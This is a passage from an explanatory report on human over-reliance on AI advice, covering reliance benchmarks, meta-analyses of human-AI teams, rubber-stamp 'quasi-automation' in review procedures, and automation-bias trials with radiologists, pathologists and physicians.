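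The formula fails when the advice equals the first estimate, since it then divides by zero. People also overshoot the advice in about 6% of cases in the literature, according to *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, and researchers customarily record these cases as a weight of 1.

### The benchmark of a rational decision-maker

Ana wrongly accepted the tool's answer 840 times and wrongly rejected it 510 times, so most of her avoidable mistakes look like over-reliance. But if nothing in the files helps her tell good advice from bad, she would do better to follow the tool every time, which means she relies on it too little. Guo, Wu and colleagues found the same contradiction in the research literature in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024). Teams of people and AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests under-reliance, but the researchers who ran the studies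 attribute this to people accepting wrong advice.

One way to measure over-reliance is to compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the tool's answer, knows from these how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the one more likely to be right. The appropriate level of reliance is the share of disagreements in which this ideal decision-maker picks the tool's answer. People over-rely if they pick the tool's answer more often than that, and under-rely if they pick it less often.

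In Ana's case, suppose some files contain a letter that the tool cannot read. Among the disagreements, the letter appears in 630 of the 1,050 cases where the tool is wrong and in 255 of the 2,550 where it is right. The ideal decision-maker keeps the official's answer whenever there is a letter and otherwise follows the tool, which is one way to get exactly Ben's results. The appropriate level of reliance falls from 100% without the letters to 75% with them, so Ana, at 80%, now over-relies slightly, whereas before she under-relied.

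| Score | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Baseline: always follow the better of the official and the tool | 8,500 |
| Benchmark: the ideal decision-maker | 8,875 |
| The ideal decision-maker, if forced to follow the tool in 80% of disagreements | 8,805 |
| Ana | 8,200 |

The table splits Ana's shortfall of 675 decisions into two parts. She loses 70 because she follows the tool slightly too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. She loses the other 605 because she follows it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. To compare experiments, they divide each loss by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, here 375. A warning to trust the tool less would address only the smaller loss, and could make Ana's results worse if she responded by rejecting more advice at random.

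Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one, participants answered questions from the American law school admission test with AI advice and did better than either people or the AI alone. The original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to help because they led people to over-rely on the AI. Participants did follow the AI too often, but this lowered their scores very little, and nearly all of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, where people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even ideal use of their judgement would have raised its score only marginally. The experiment could therefore hardly have shown people improving on the AI.

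The benchmark has a practical weakness when every case is a unique text. The data then contain only one outcome per case, so an "ideal" decision-maker fitted to them already knows the answers. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculated a more cautious version that groups similar cases, and reached the same conclusions. Real officials know far less about the tool's strengths than the ideal decision-maker does, so falling short of the benchmark does not prove carelessness.

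In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) measure how much better an ideal decision-maker could do with a person's decisions plus some further information than with the decisions alone. If an AI's predictions add a lot, they contain useful information that the person is missing. In an experiment with crowdworkers, an AI with more of this complementary information improved people's decisions more. A high score on a standard test does not guarantee such a gain, because people may misread the AI's advice or give it the wrong weight, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out.

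### Does adding a human help?

Measuring reliance fairly requires three scores on the same cases: the human alone, the tool alone, and the human with the tool. Many studies report only the first and the last. In such a study, Ana would look like a success because the tool raises her from 7,000 correct decisions to 8,200. Readers would also need the tool's own score of 8,500 to see that her participation lowers accuracy.

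*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported scores for people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. It reports the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation, corrected for small samples. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

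| Type of experiment | Human with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |
| Human better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than human | −0.54 |

The last two rows are the most important for advisory systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 90%.

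Arithmetic supports their reading. Someone who switches to the AI's answer at random, as Ana does, always scores between the human and the tool. Participants could have reached 69% on the hotel reviews by following the AI in a random 78% of disagreements. Random switching can't produce the 90% scored on the bird images, because the human and the AI separately scored 81% and 73%. The people classifying birds must have chosen well when to follow the AI, or the advice must have prompted them to look again.

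The experiments behind these averages differed greatly, and their participants ranged from doctors to crowdworkers. The averages also measure only performance on the task. An institution may want a human to decide for legal or ethical reasons, even if that makes decisions somewhat less accurate.

The pattern has persisted with newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier collection. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the agents' errors may remain.

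Laboratory experiments may also understate what people can learn to do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical study gave participants about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no information about whether their answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback. When people received explanations without feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When people received both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.3), though too uncertain to rule out zero. None of the studies varied feedback at random, so other differences between them could be responsible. Many real decision-makers get no prompt feedback either, so the negative estimate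 may be more realistic for them.

### More willing to use the tool, less accurate with it

Letting people adjust a tool's predictions can make them more likely to use the tool but make the results less accurate. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American school pupils had ranked in a national mathematics test. Participants saw a short profile of each pupil and chose whether to get a prediction from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers matched the two sources to give nearly identical predictions and told participants that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. They let 184 participants adjust the prediction they received, while the other 108 had to use it unchanged.

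Participants who could not adjust the model's predictions chose the model 66% of the time, and the option to adjust raised this by 7 percentage points. It also raised the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles, so people did slightly worse than if they had left the predictions alone, even though they had a financial incentive to be accurate.

These participants changed 63% of the predictions, and the average change was 6.9 percentiles, counting unchanged predictions as zero. But they adjusted 60% of the predictions that were off by 26 percentiles or more, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors. When they did adjust a badly wrong prediction, they moved it less than they moved the others.

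Sele and Chugunova conclude that the participants failed as an "emergency brake", but the task gave them little chance to succeed. They saw the same profile that the model used, so they were no better placed to predict when a pupil would do far better or worse than it suggested. An official who can telephone the claimant, or a judge who can question the defendant, may have information that the system lacks.

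## When does a human in the loop become a rubber stamp?

To correct a system's mistake by telephoning the claimant, an official needs time to make the call and authority to act on the answer. An official who lacks either is only signing off the system's decision. *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Ben Wagner, 2019) calls this "quasi-automation", in which humans serve as "a basic rubber-stamping mechanism" in an otherwise completely automated process.

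Wagner worried mainly about a legal loophole. Many rules that protect people from automated decisions apply only when no human takes part, so a company can escape them by adding someone who clicks "approve". The EU's data protection law, for example, restricts decisions that software makes alone and gives people extra rights to information about those decisions. European regulators had already written that "a token gesture" does not count as human involvement, but someone still has to judge whether a particular review is genuine.

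### Wagner's three cases

Wagner cites studies showing that the driver of a partly self-driving car needs about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. That is too slow for most emergencies. Wagner suggests that the driver is there to reassure the public and to be liable after an accident. Such a car is not an advisory system, since it acts unless the driver intervenes, but the driver's formal control gives them as little real control as someone who rubber-stamps an AI's advice.

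In Wagner's second case, police run airline booking data through software that estimates how likely each passenger is to belong to a criminal group, and officers then decide whom to search at the border. They can in theory ignore the software, but Wagner thinks they hardly ever do, partly because the police also use searches to test it, so even a search that finds nothing is useful to them. He adds that an EU border guard has on average 12 seconds to judge whether a traveller is legitimate. His evidence is thin, consisting largely of conversations with people who know the field, and he gives no count of how often officers ignored the software.

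The third case is content moderation at Facebook. Software chose which complaints reached the moderators, and other software checked their answers for consistency. Moderators had a few seconds for each item, and low-paid workers in the Philippines went through thousands a day. Wagner argues that Facebook employed these workers partly because software could not yet do the work, and partly to give the impression that humans were in charge.

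### Seven criteria and one invented office

Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. In a hypothetical city office, an advisory system recommends paying or refusing housing benefit. Leila, a caseworker, has a target of 70 claims in a seven-hour day, or six minutes per claim. She can skim a file in three minutes and accept the recommendation with one click. Reading the file properly takes 15 minutes. If she disagrees, she must write a justification and get a supervisor's approval, which takes another 20 minutes.

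| Criterion | Sign of quasi-automation | Leila's office |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Little time per case | Six minutes for a file that takes 15 to read |
| Qualification | Little skill in the task | Eight years' experience, but no training in how the system fails |
| Liability | Heavy liability for failures | She signs the letter and answers for mistakes in it |
| Support | Little help with demanding work | Nobody to consult about hard cases |
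| Adaptation | The person must adapt to the system | She has to fit her reasons into the system's codes |
| Information | Relevant facts are missing | Claimants' letters are in a separate database |
| Agency | No authority to change decisions, or rare use of it | Full authority, but she disagrees in only 1% of cases |

Suppose the system is wrong about seven of the day's 70 claims. Reading every file properly would take Leila 17.5 hours. If she skims them all, she has 210 minutes left. Each file she then reads properly takes 12 minutes more than a skim, and each disagreement with the system takes another 20. If half the files she picks for a proper reading contain a mistake, each correction takes 44 minutes, and she can correct four of the seven errors. If only one in five contains a mistake, each correction takes 80 minutes, and she can correct two.

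Leila may reject any recommendation, but the target limits how many she can reject in a day, however skilled and determined she is. The justification form also makes a large difference. If she could disagree with one click and half the files she picked contained a mistake, she would have time to correct all seven.

The criteria give mixed results for Leila because she has experience and formal authority. Wagner gives no thresholds or weights, so an assessor can use the criteria to describe a job but not to decide whether it is quasi-automated. Liability is especially hard to interpret, since surgeons also carry heavy liability and people don't regard them as rubber stamps. It suggests quasi-automation only when it far exceeds the person's control, which fits Wagner's view that people with little agency should not carry high liability.

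### What the human's answer can change

A person's influence also depends on what the procedure does with their answer. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe this with ideas from computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can compute. They treat a decision process as a program that stops at certain points for a human to answer a question, then continues with the answer. A question is "real" only if different answers leave different sets of possible results, not counting the power to halt the program.

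| Type | Real questions | Example: planning a car journey |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The program offers one route, which the driver accepts or rejects |
| Endpoint action | One, whose answer becomes the result | The program offers several routes, and the driver picks one |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly without limit | Driver and program work out the departure time, the kind of route and the stops together |

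Mathematically, a program under trivial monitoring computes the same function no matter who is watching. An endpoint action is a "many-one reduction", in which the program consults an outside source once and outputs the source's answer. Involved interaction is a "Turing reduction", in which the program can consult the source as often as it needs.

Leila's review is an endpoint action because she can replace a refusal with a payment. If she could only approve or block a recommendation, she would be a trivial monitor. But this classification describes what she can change, and in practice she may change nothing. A procedure can therefore give a person the authority to change decisions and still be quasi-automated. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to show that a person's involvement is more than a facade.

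They favour involved interaction where possible, because with each question the human learns something about what the program is doing and gets another chance to influence it. It can also make a large choice manageable, since someone can answer twenty yes-or-no questions but cannot sensibly choose from a list of the million or so possible combinations of answers. But responsibility becomes harder to trace. After a long exchange, it may be impossible to tell which step caused a mistake, whereas it is obvious who gave a single approval at the end. More questions also do not guarantee more influence, since many small answers may barely affect the result.

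### How rubber-stamping arises without anyone intending it

Each rule in Leila's office could have been made for a good reason. Managers bought the system to shorten the queue and set the target to match. The supplier asked for written reasons for disagreement so it could find and fix errors. The IT department kept claimants' letters in a separate database to protect their privacy, and the lawyers wanted a named official on every decision so claimants would know whom to contact. They didn't want Leila to stop judging cases, but none of them was in charge of how the rules worked together.

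The target time per case can also shrink. Once staff start skimming, recorded times fall, and managers who set the next target from those records will conclude that staff have time to spare.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve false assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much of human reviewers. Two concern the technology: that a system will meet only the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. Three concern the reviewers: that they know what to do, are able to do it and have intentions that fit the role. The other seven concern the combination of the two:

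- automation does not influence human judgement;
- a decision is not automated if a human supervises it;
- the reviewer has the authority to decide;
- the reviewer has workable means of overriding the system;
- humans and machines do better together;
- explanations improve oversight;
- oversight can make up for a system's defects.

Some of the EDPS's examples resemble Leila's office. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review because their performance targets put volume ahead of accuracy. In Polish job centres, advisers could override software that sorted unemployed people into categories, but some local managers deliberately discouraged or forbade this, to protect themselves from scrutiny from above rather than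 to automate the decision.

The British Home Office uses software that recommends action in immigration cases. According to Privacy International, a campaign group that examined documents about the tool, officials must give an explanation if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it. The Home Office says, in an account included in a document from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, that the tool only makes recommendations, that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them, and that staff are encouraged to reject unsuitable ones. These accounts can both be true, since the encouragement may be sincere even though explaining each rejection takes time. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues on company emissions, a similar imbalance made people accept more suggestions, whether right or wrong.

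Language models may add to the pressure to rubber-stamp because their output is fluent. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on these models, distinguishes substantive review, in which someone questions the evidence and reasoning, from ceremonial sign-off. It reports repeated warnings in the literature that review becomes ceremonial when reviewers are overloaded or the output is sufficiently fluent. If Leila's system drafted polished refusal letters, weak cases would look much like strong ones, and skimming a letter would give her less reason to open the file.

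The EDPS proposes a presumption of automation where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The organisation would have to treat the system as if it made the decisions itself, and supervise it accordingly. It is unclear how many workplaces this would cover. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), who studied consumer lending, point to a lack of empirical research on the conditions in which humans in the loop actually work.

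### Blame and the moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that human operators can take the blame when a technical system fails, even though they had little control over it. On this view, they protect the system's reputation much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water because they thought too much water was flowing. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures". But a relief valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks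 about trouble with a clogged pipe. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to judging their actions apart from the control room and the management that shaped them.

The same question arose in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision. It repeatedly misclassified her and warned the safety driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver had been looking down for about six seconds and, according to the EDPS, was watching a television show on her phone. Criminal and civil liability fell on her, not on the company.

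This blame had some basis, since a driver watching the road might have seen the pedestrian without any warning. But Uber had given her a job of watching and doing nothing for long stretches, which people do badly. Chiodo and colleagues sort failures of human oversight into five categories: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human and outside circumstances. They find all five in this case, counting the law's failure to hold the company to account as an outside circumstance.

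Misplaced blame can also keep a bad procedure in place. If the city can answer every complaint by pointing to Leila's signature, it has less reason to improve the system or give her more time. Leila will also find a mistake easier to defend if she followed the recommendation. Wagner criticises "binary liability", the habit of blaming either the human or the machine, and prefers civil aviation's approach. Under an EU regulation on reporting aviation incidents, a "just culture" is one in which front-line staff are not punished for decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence is not tolerated.

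### Is rare disagreement a bad sign?

Wagner's seventh criterion is that the human has the authority to change decisions and uses it regularly. If the person very rarely disagrees, Wagner considers it "highly likely" that they have too little agency. This test works in Leila's office, where the system is wrong in 10% of cases and she disagrees in only 1%. It is misleading when the tool is usually right, because even a careful reviewer would then rarely disagree.

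If an improved system is wrong once in 200 cases, a perfect reviewer would disagree with it in 0.5% of cases and do badly by Wagner's criterion. A colleague who disagreed in 5% of cases would look more independent, but at least nine in ten of his overrides would be mistakes. If regulators demanded regular disagreement, managers could also satisfy them by telling staff to reject a few recommendations each week.

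An auditor should compare the override rate with the tool's error rate, which requires independent checks on a sample of cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on the review of AI-written software, concludes that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. This is true only over enough cases. If the tool makes one error in 200 cases, even a perfect reviewer has a 61% chance of finding nothing to correct in the first 100. Over 1,000 cases, that chance falls below 1%, and a record without overrides becomes strong evidence of rubber-stamping.

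Planted errors provide a more direct test. Airport security already uses them. The EDPS describes software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. A benefits office could likewise slip invented claims with wrong recommendations into the queue. If Leila usually caught one such error in ten, she would have only a 4% chance of missing 30 in a row, so 30 misses would show that her review caught very little. The planted errors would have to resemble the system's real ones, because a reviewer may catch crude mistakes and still miss subtle ones. The test also can't cover kinds of error that nobody has noticed yet.

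Records of the work itself can help to explain a poor result:

- how long reviews take, compared with how long a competent review needs;
- what officials concluded before they saw the recommendation, where the office records this;
- their reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends along with audits of a sample of agreements;
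- what training they received, and whether supervisors upheld or reversed their overrides.

None of these is conclusive, because a file can stay open on the screen while the official does something else, and staff can paste the same reason into every case. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore calls for qualitative reviews of individual cases alongside the figures, and warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight. An auditor might take ten files Leila approved and ask her what would have changed her mind.

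### Looking human and being human

People outside the office see only a letter with an official's name on it. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, therefore distinguish whether a human really influences a decision from whether one appears to.

| | A human has real influence | No human has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to be involved** | Manifest humanity | Skeuomorphic humanity |
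| **No human appears to be involved** | Faux automation | Full automation |

A skeuomorph is a design feature that has lost its function but survives as ornament, such as the shutter click of a phone camera. "Skeuomorphic humanity" describes a human role in decision-making that has likewise become ornamental. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues give the example of a clerk at an American vehicle registration office who rejects a digital insurance card because the rules require paper. The applicant may plead with the clerk, who has no power to make an exception. Applicants in this position lose a real opportunity to contest the decision. Voters lose something too, since they can hardly debate whether to automate a decision if they believe a person is making it.

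Brennan-Marquez and colleagues treat their term as equivalent to Wagner's quasi-automation, but it is broader, because it also covers chatbots that people mistake for humans. Wagner sees content moderators as people with too little time to decide anything, while Brennan-Marquez and colleagues see faux automation, in which users blame software for judgements that people made. Both views are partly right, since a moderator can decide whether one picture stays up but has no say over the rules or which pictures arrive. A few seconds may also be enough for an obvious case. As Brennan-Marquez and colleagues acknowledge, influence comes in degrees, which a two-column table cannot show.

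If the public objected to token review, organisations would have a reason to avoid it. An earlier study by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people see human judges as fairer than AI judges. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a human reviewer would remove this difference. In two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. The researchers also varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief (Hermstrüwer, 2026).

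Adding a human reviewer, even one who did only a minimal review, eliminated the difference in perceived fairness among White and conservative participants but only reduced it among Black liberals.

Courts have less incentive to review recommendations carefully if the public considers brief reviews just as fair. In a court with 10,000 bail decisions a year, 30-minute reviews would take judges 5,000 hours, while two-minute reviews would take about 330. The other 4,670 hours would gain the court no public approval. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. Publishing review times might not help much, since participants in the experiments were told the reviews were brief and still did not mind.

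Real defendants may be less tolerant than these participants, who were judging other people's cases. Each participant also saw only one type of procedure, and someone who could compare a two-minute review with a thorough one might well object to the shorter one. Until people can make that comparison, pressure for thorough review has to come mainly from auditors and appeal courts, which can read the case files.

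## What happens when doctors receive wrong advice?

Researchers can measure over-reliance only if they know which advice was wrong, and in medicine they often do. A biopsy or several years of follow-up can show whether an old mammogram contained a cancer. Researchers can then attach wrong advice to such cases and see how doctors respond, without endangering any patient.

Some experiments compare doctors' answers when the advice is wrong with their answers when it is right. The difference combines the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. In other experiments, the same doctors read the same cases with and without the software. This comes closer to measuring the effect of the advice, although people also change their minds between readings for no particular reason.

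### Wrong categories on mammograms

Radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS, which helps determine what care the patient receives next. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what appeared to be an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

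| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot when the suggestion was wrong but made almost no difference when it was right. Still, the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, gave the wrong rating more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. Dratsch said this surprised him, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

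At these rates, the inexperienced radiologists would get about 25 of the last 40 mammograms right and the very experienced ones 28 or 29, compared with 28 for someone who copied every suggestion.

The drop of 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists does not measure the harm done by wrong advice, because nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion. Some radiologists would have got the 12 difficult ratings wrong anyway. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that the system was simulated, that the ratings had no consequences for patients, and that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use. But the high error rate could have distorted the result in either direction. Radiologists who see errors this frequently have more chances to become suspicious than those whose software is nearly always right.

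A later experiment found a smaller effect. Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan gave six radiologists 200 mammograms with suggestions from a real AI system, but secretly shifted 30% of the suggestions by one category. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the radiologists followed the altered suggestion in 65 of 180 cases (36%) when they saw it before judging the mammogram themselves. When they judged first, they changed a correct rating to match the altered suggestion in 61 of 180 cases (34%). Judging first seems to have given them little protection.

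### False alarms and missed cancers

About 2% of people have a brain aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel that can burst. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested how radiologists respond when commercial software flags an aneurysm that does not exist. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software and once without. On ten of the scans, the software raised a false alarm, typically by mistaking a harmless loop or branch of a vessel for an aneurysm.

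| Response to the 10 false alarms, 3 radiologists per group | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced: certain there was no aneurysm | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced: certain there was no aneurysm | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced: certain there was no aneurysm | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Inexperienced: recommended a follow-up MRI scan | 9 | 21 |
| Very experienced: recommended a follow-up MRI scan | 8 | 6 |

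The inexperienced radiologists, who had at most a year of training in brain imaging, also benefited most from the software. They found all the real aneurysms with it, compared with 69% without it. Average reading time across all nine radiologists fell from 179 to 136 seconds.

Two participants said they would feel compelled to follow up on a flag for legal reasons even if they doubted it. McLaughlin and Spiess model this fear of blame, which experience might not remove.

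False alarms matter because aneurysms are rare. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 scans, of which 20 show an aneurysm. Software that finds 19 of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 scans will produce 49 false alarms, so 72% of its flags will be wrong. A junior doctor who orders another scan for most flags will send many healthy people for tests.

The study had only three radiologists at each level of experience. It also provides little evidence about aneurysms that the software misses, because the researchers chose scans on which it had raised false alarms or made correct findings.

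*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when AI software misses something. Ten radiologists and other readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a device tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with commercial AI software. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 healthy cases that it flagged.

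For cancers that the software missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. The readers also rested their eyes on these images less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. This fits the explanation that people look less carefully when a machine gives no warning, although the change in eye movements was small.

False alarms did not have the same effect. With AI, the readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases it wrongly flagged, up from 21% without it. This may be because a flag points to a particular spot, which an experienced reader can examine and dismiss, whereas the AI marks no spot when it misses a cancer. But all the readers worked without AI first, and if they had become less inclined to report suspected cancers by the second round, that alone would have led them to miss more cancers and clear more healthy cases. The researchers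 also acknowledge that the readers had little experience with AI, according to *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026).

These two studies suggest that clinical experience protects better against false alarms than against omissions. They covered different diseases and few people, so the comparison is tentative.

### Time pressure

Pathologists often estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because some genetic tests need a minimum share to work. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to make this estimate for 20 images. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with a working AI system that was accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half the images.

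An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, participants switched from their own earlier answer to the AI's side of this threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and made a new one in 38. Rosbach and colleagues therefore report an automation bias rate of 7% (38 of 560).

This 7% is not the chance that wrong advice will mislead a pathologist. The 560 estimates include cases where the AI was right, so the chance must be higher when the AI is wrong. But some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, since a pathologist who estimates 26% one week may well estimate 24% two weeks later.

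The AI still improved the estimates overall. The average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Estimates can move closer to the truth in most cases and still cross the threshold in the wrong direction in a few, so whether the advice looks helpful or harmful depends on which result a hospital cares about.

Time pressure did not increase the number of harmful changes, which was 19 both with and without the countdown. But the estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. Participants also gave the AI's figure more weight when they were short of time. In a statistical model of their final estimates, its weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of their own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

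Giving the AI more weight under time pressure may be reasonable, since people's own estimates were worse when they had to hurry. But this leaves them less protected when the AI is badly wrong. A countdown also only partly reproduces the pressure in a hospital, which comes from the number of cases waiting.

### Physicians trained to use AI

A language model can give a doctor a whole diagnosis with an argument for it, which is harder to check than a mark on a scan. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested whether doctors would still follow a model's mistakes after learning about the weaknesses of such models. They published the trial in *NEJM AI* in 2026 as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

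The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o and conventional medical resources, but did not have to. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive GPT-4o's unmodified recommendations. The other half received recommendations with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases.

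Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

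These averages cover all six cases, including three in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors lowered scores only in the other three, the raw difference of 11.6 points in the reasoning score becomes about 23 points in those cases. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted the model at all. If the errors affected only those participants, their scores in the three cases with errors fell by about 33 points.

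Twenty hours of training did not prevent automation bias in these physicians. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. In 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested cues about the model's accuracy as a further safeguard, with 72 AI-trained physicians.

### Harm from errors and the value of the tool

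The trial measured the harm of the model's errors by comparing flawed advice with error-free advice. It did not measure whether the model helped overall, because no physician worked without it. Physicians who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. The model, though wrong in half the cases, improved their work if they would have scored 65% on their own, but made it worse if they would have scored 80%.

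The net value depends on three scores: *u* for doctors without advice, *r* for doctors with right advice and *w* for doctors with wrong advice. A tool helps on average as long as its error rate is below

(*r* − *u*) / (*r* − *w*)

In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, *r* was about 85 and *w* about 62, again assuming that the harm was confined to the three flawed cases. If *u* were 65, the tool would help as long as it was wrong in fewer than 87% of cases. If *u* were 80, that limit would fall to 22%. A rare but fatal mistake may barely change an average, so a hospital might reject a tool that passes this test.

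Some trials have included a group without AI. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial, also conducted in Pakistan, in which 58 physicians completed up to six written cases after training in the use of AI. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The model alone scored about 11 points higher than the physicians who used it. We cannot assume that physicians in the other trial would also have scored 42.6% without AI, because the cases may have differed in difficulty, but the result suggests that such advice can have a large net benefit.

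By contrast, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier trial with 50 physicians, found almost no benefit. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Training might explain the difference between the trials, since the Pakistani physicians had it and the physicians in the earlier trial did not necessarily. But the Pakistani physicians also had more room to improve, because they scored much lower without AI, and neither trial assigned training at random.

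Doctors can follow most of a tool's errors and still do much better with it. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, the AI was wrong in 12% of cases, and the readers followed 70% of its misses and 76% of its false alarms. Yet their overall score for telling normal from abnormal findings rose from 68.9% without the AI to 90.0% with it, on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

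### What expertise changes

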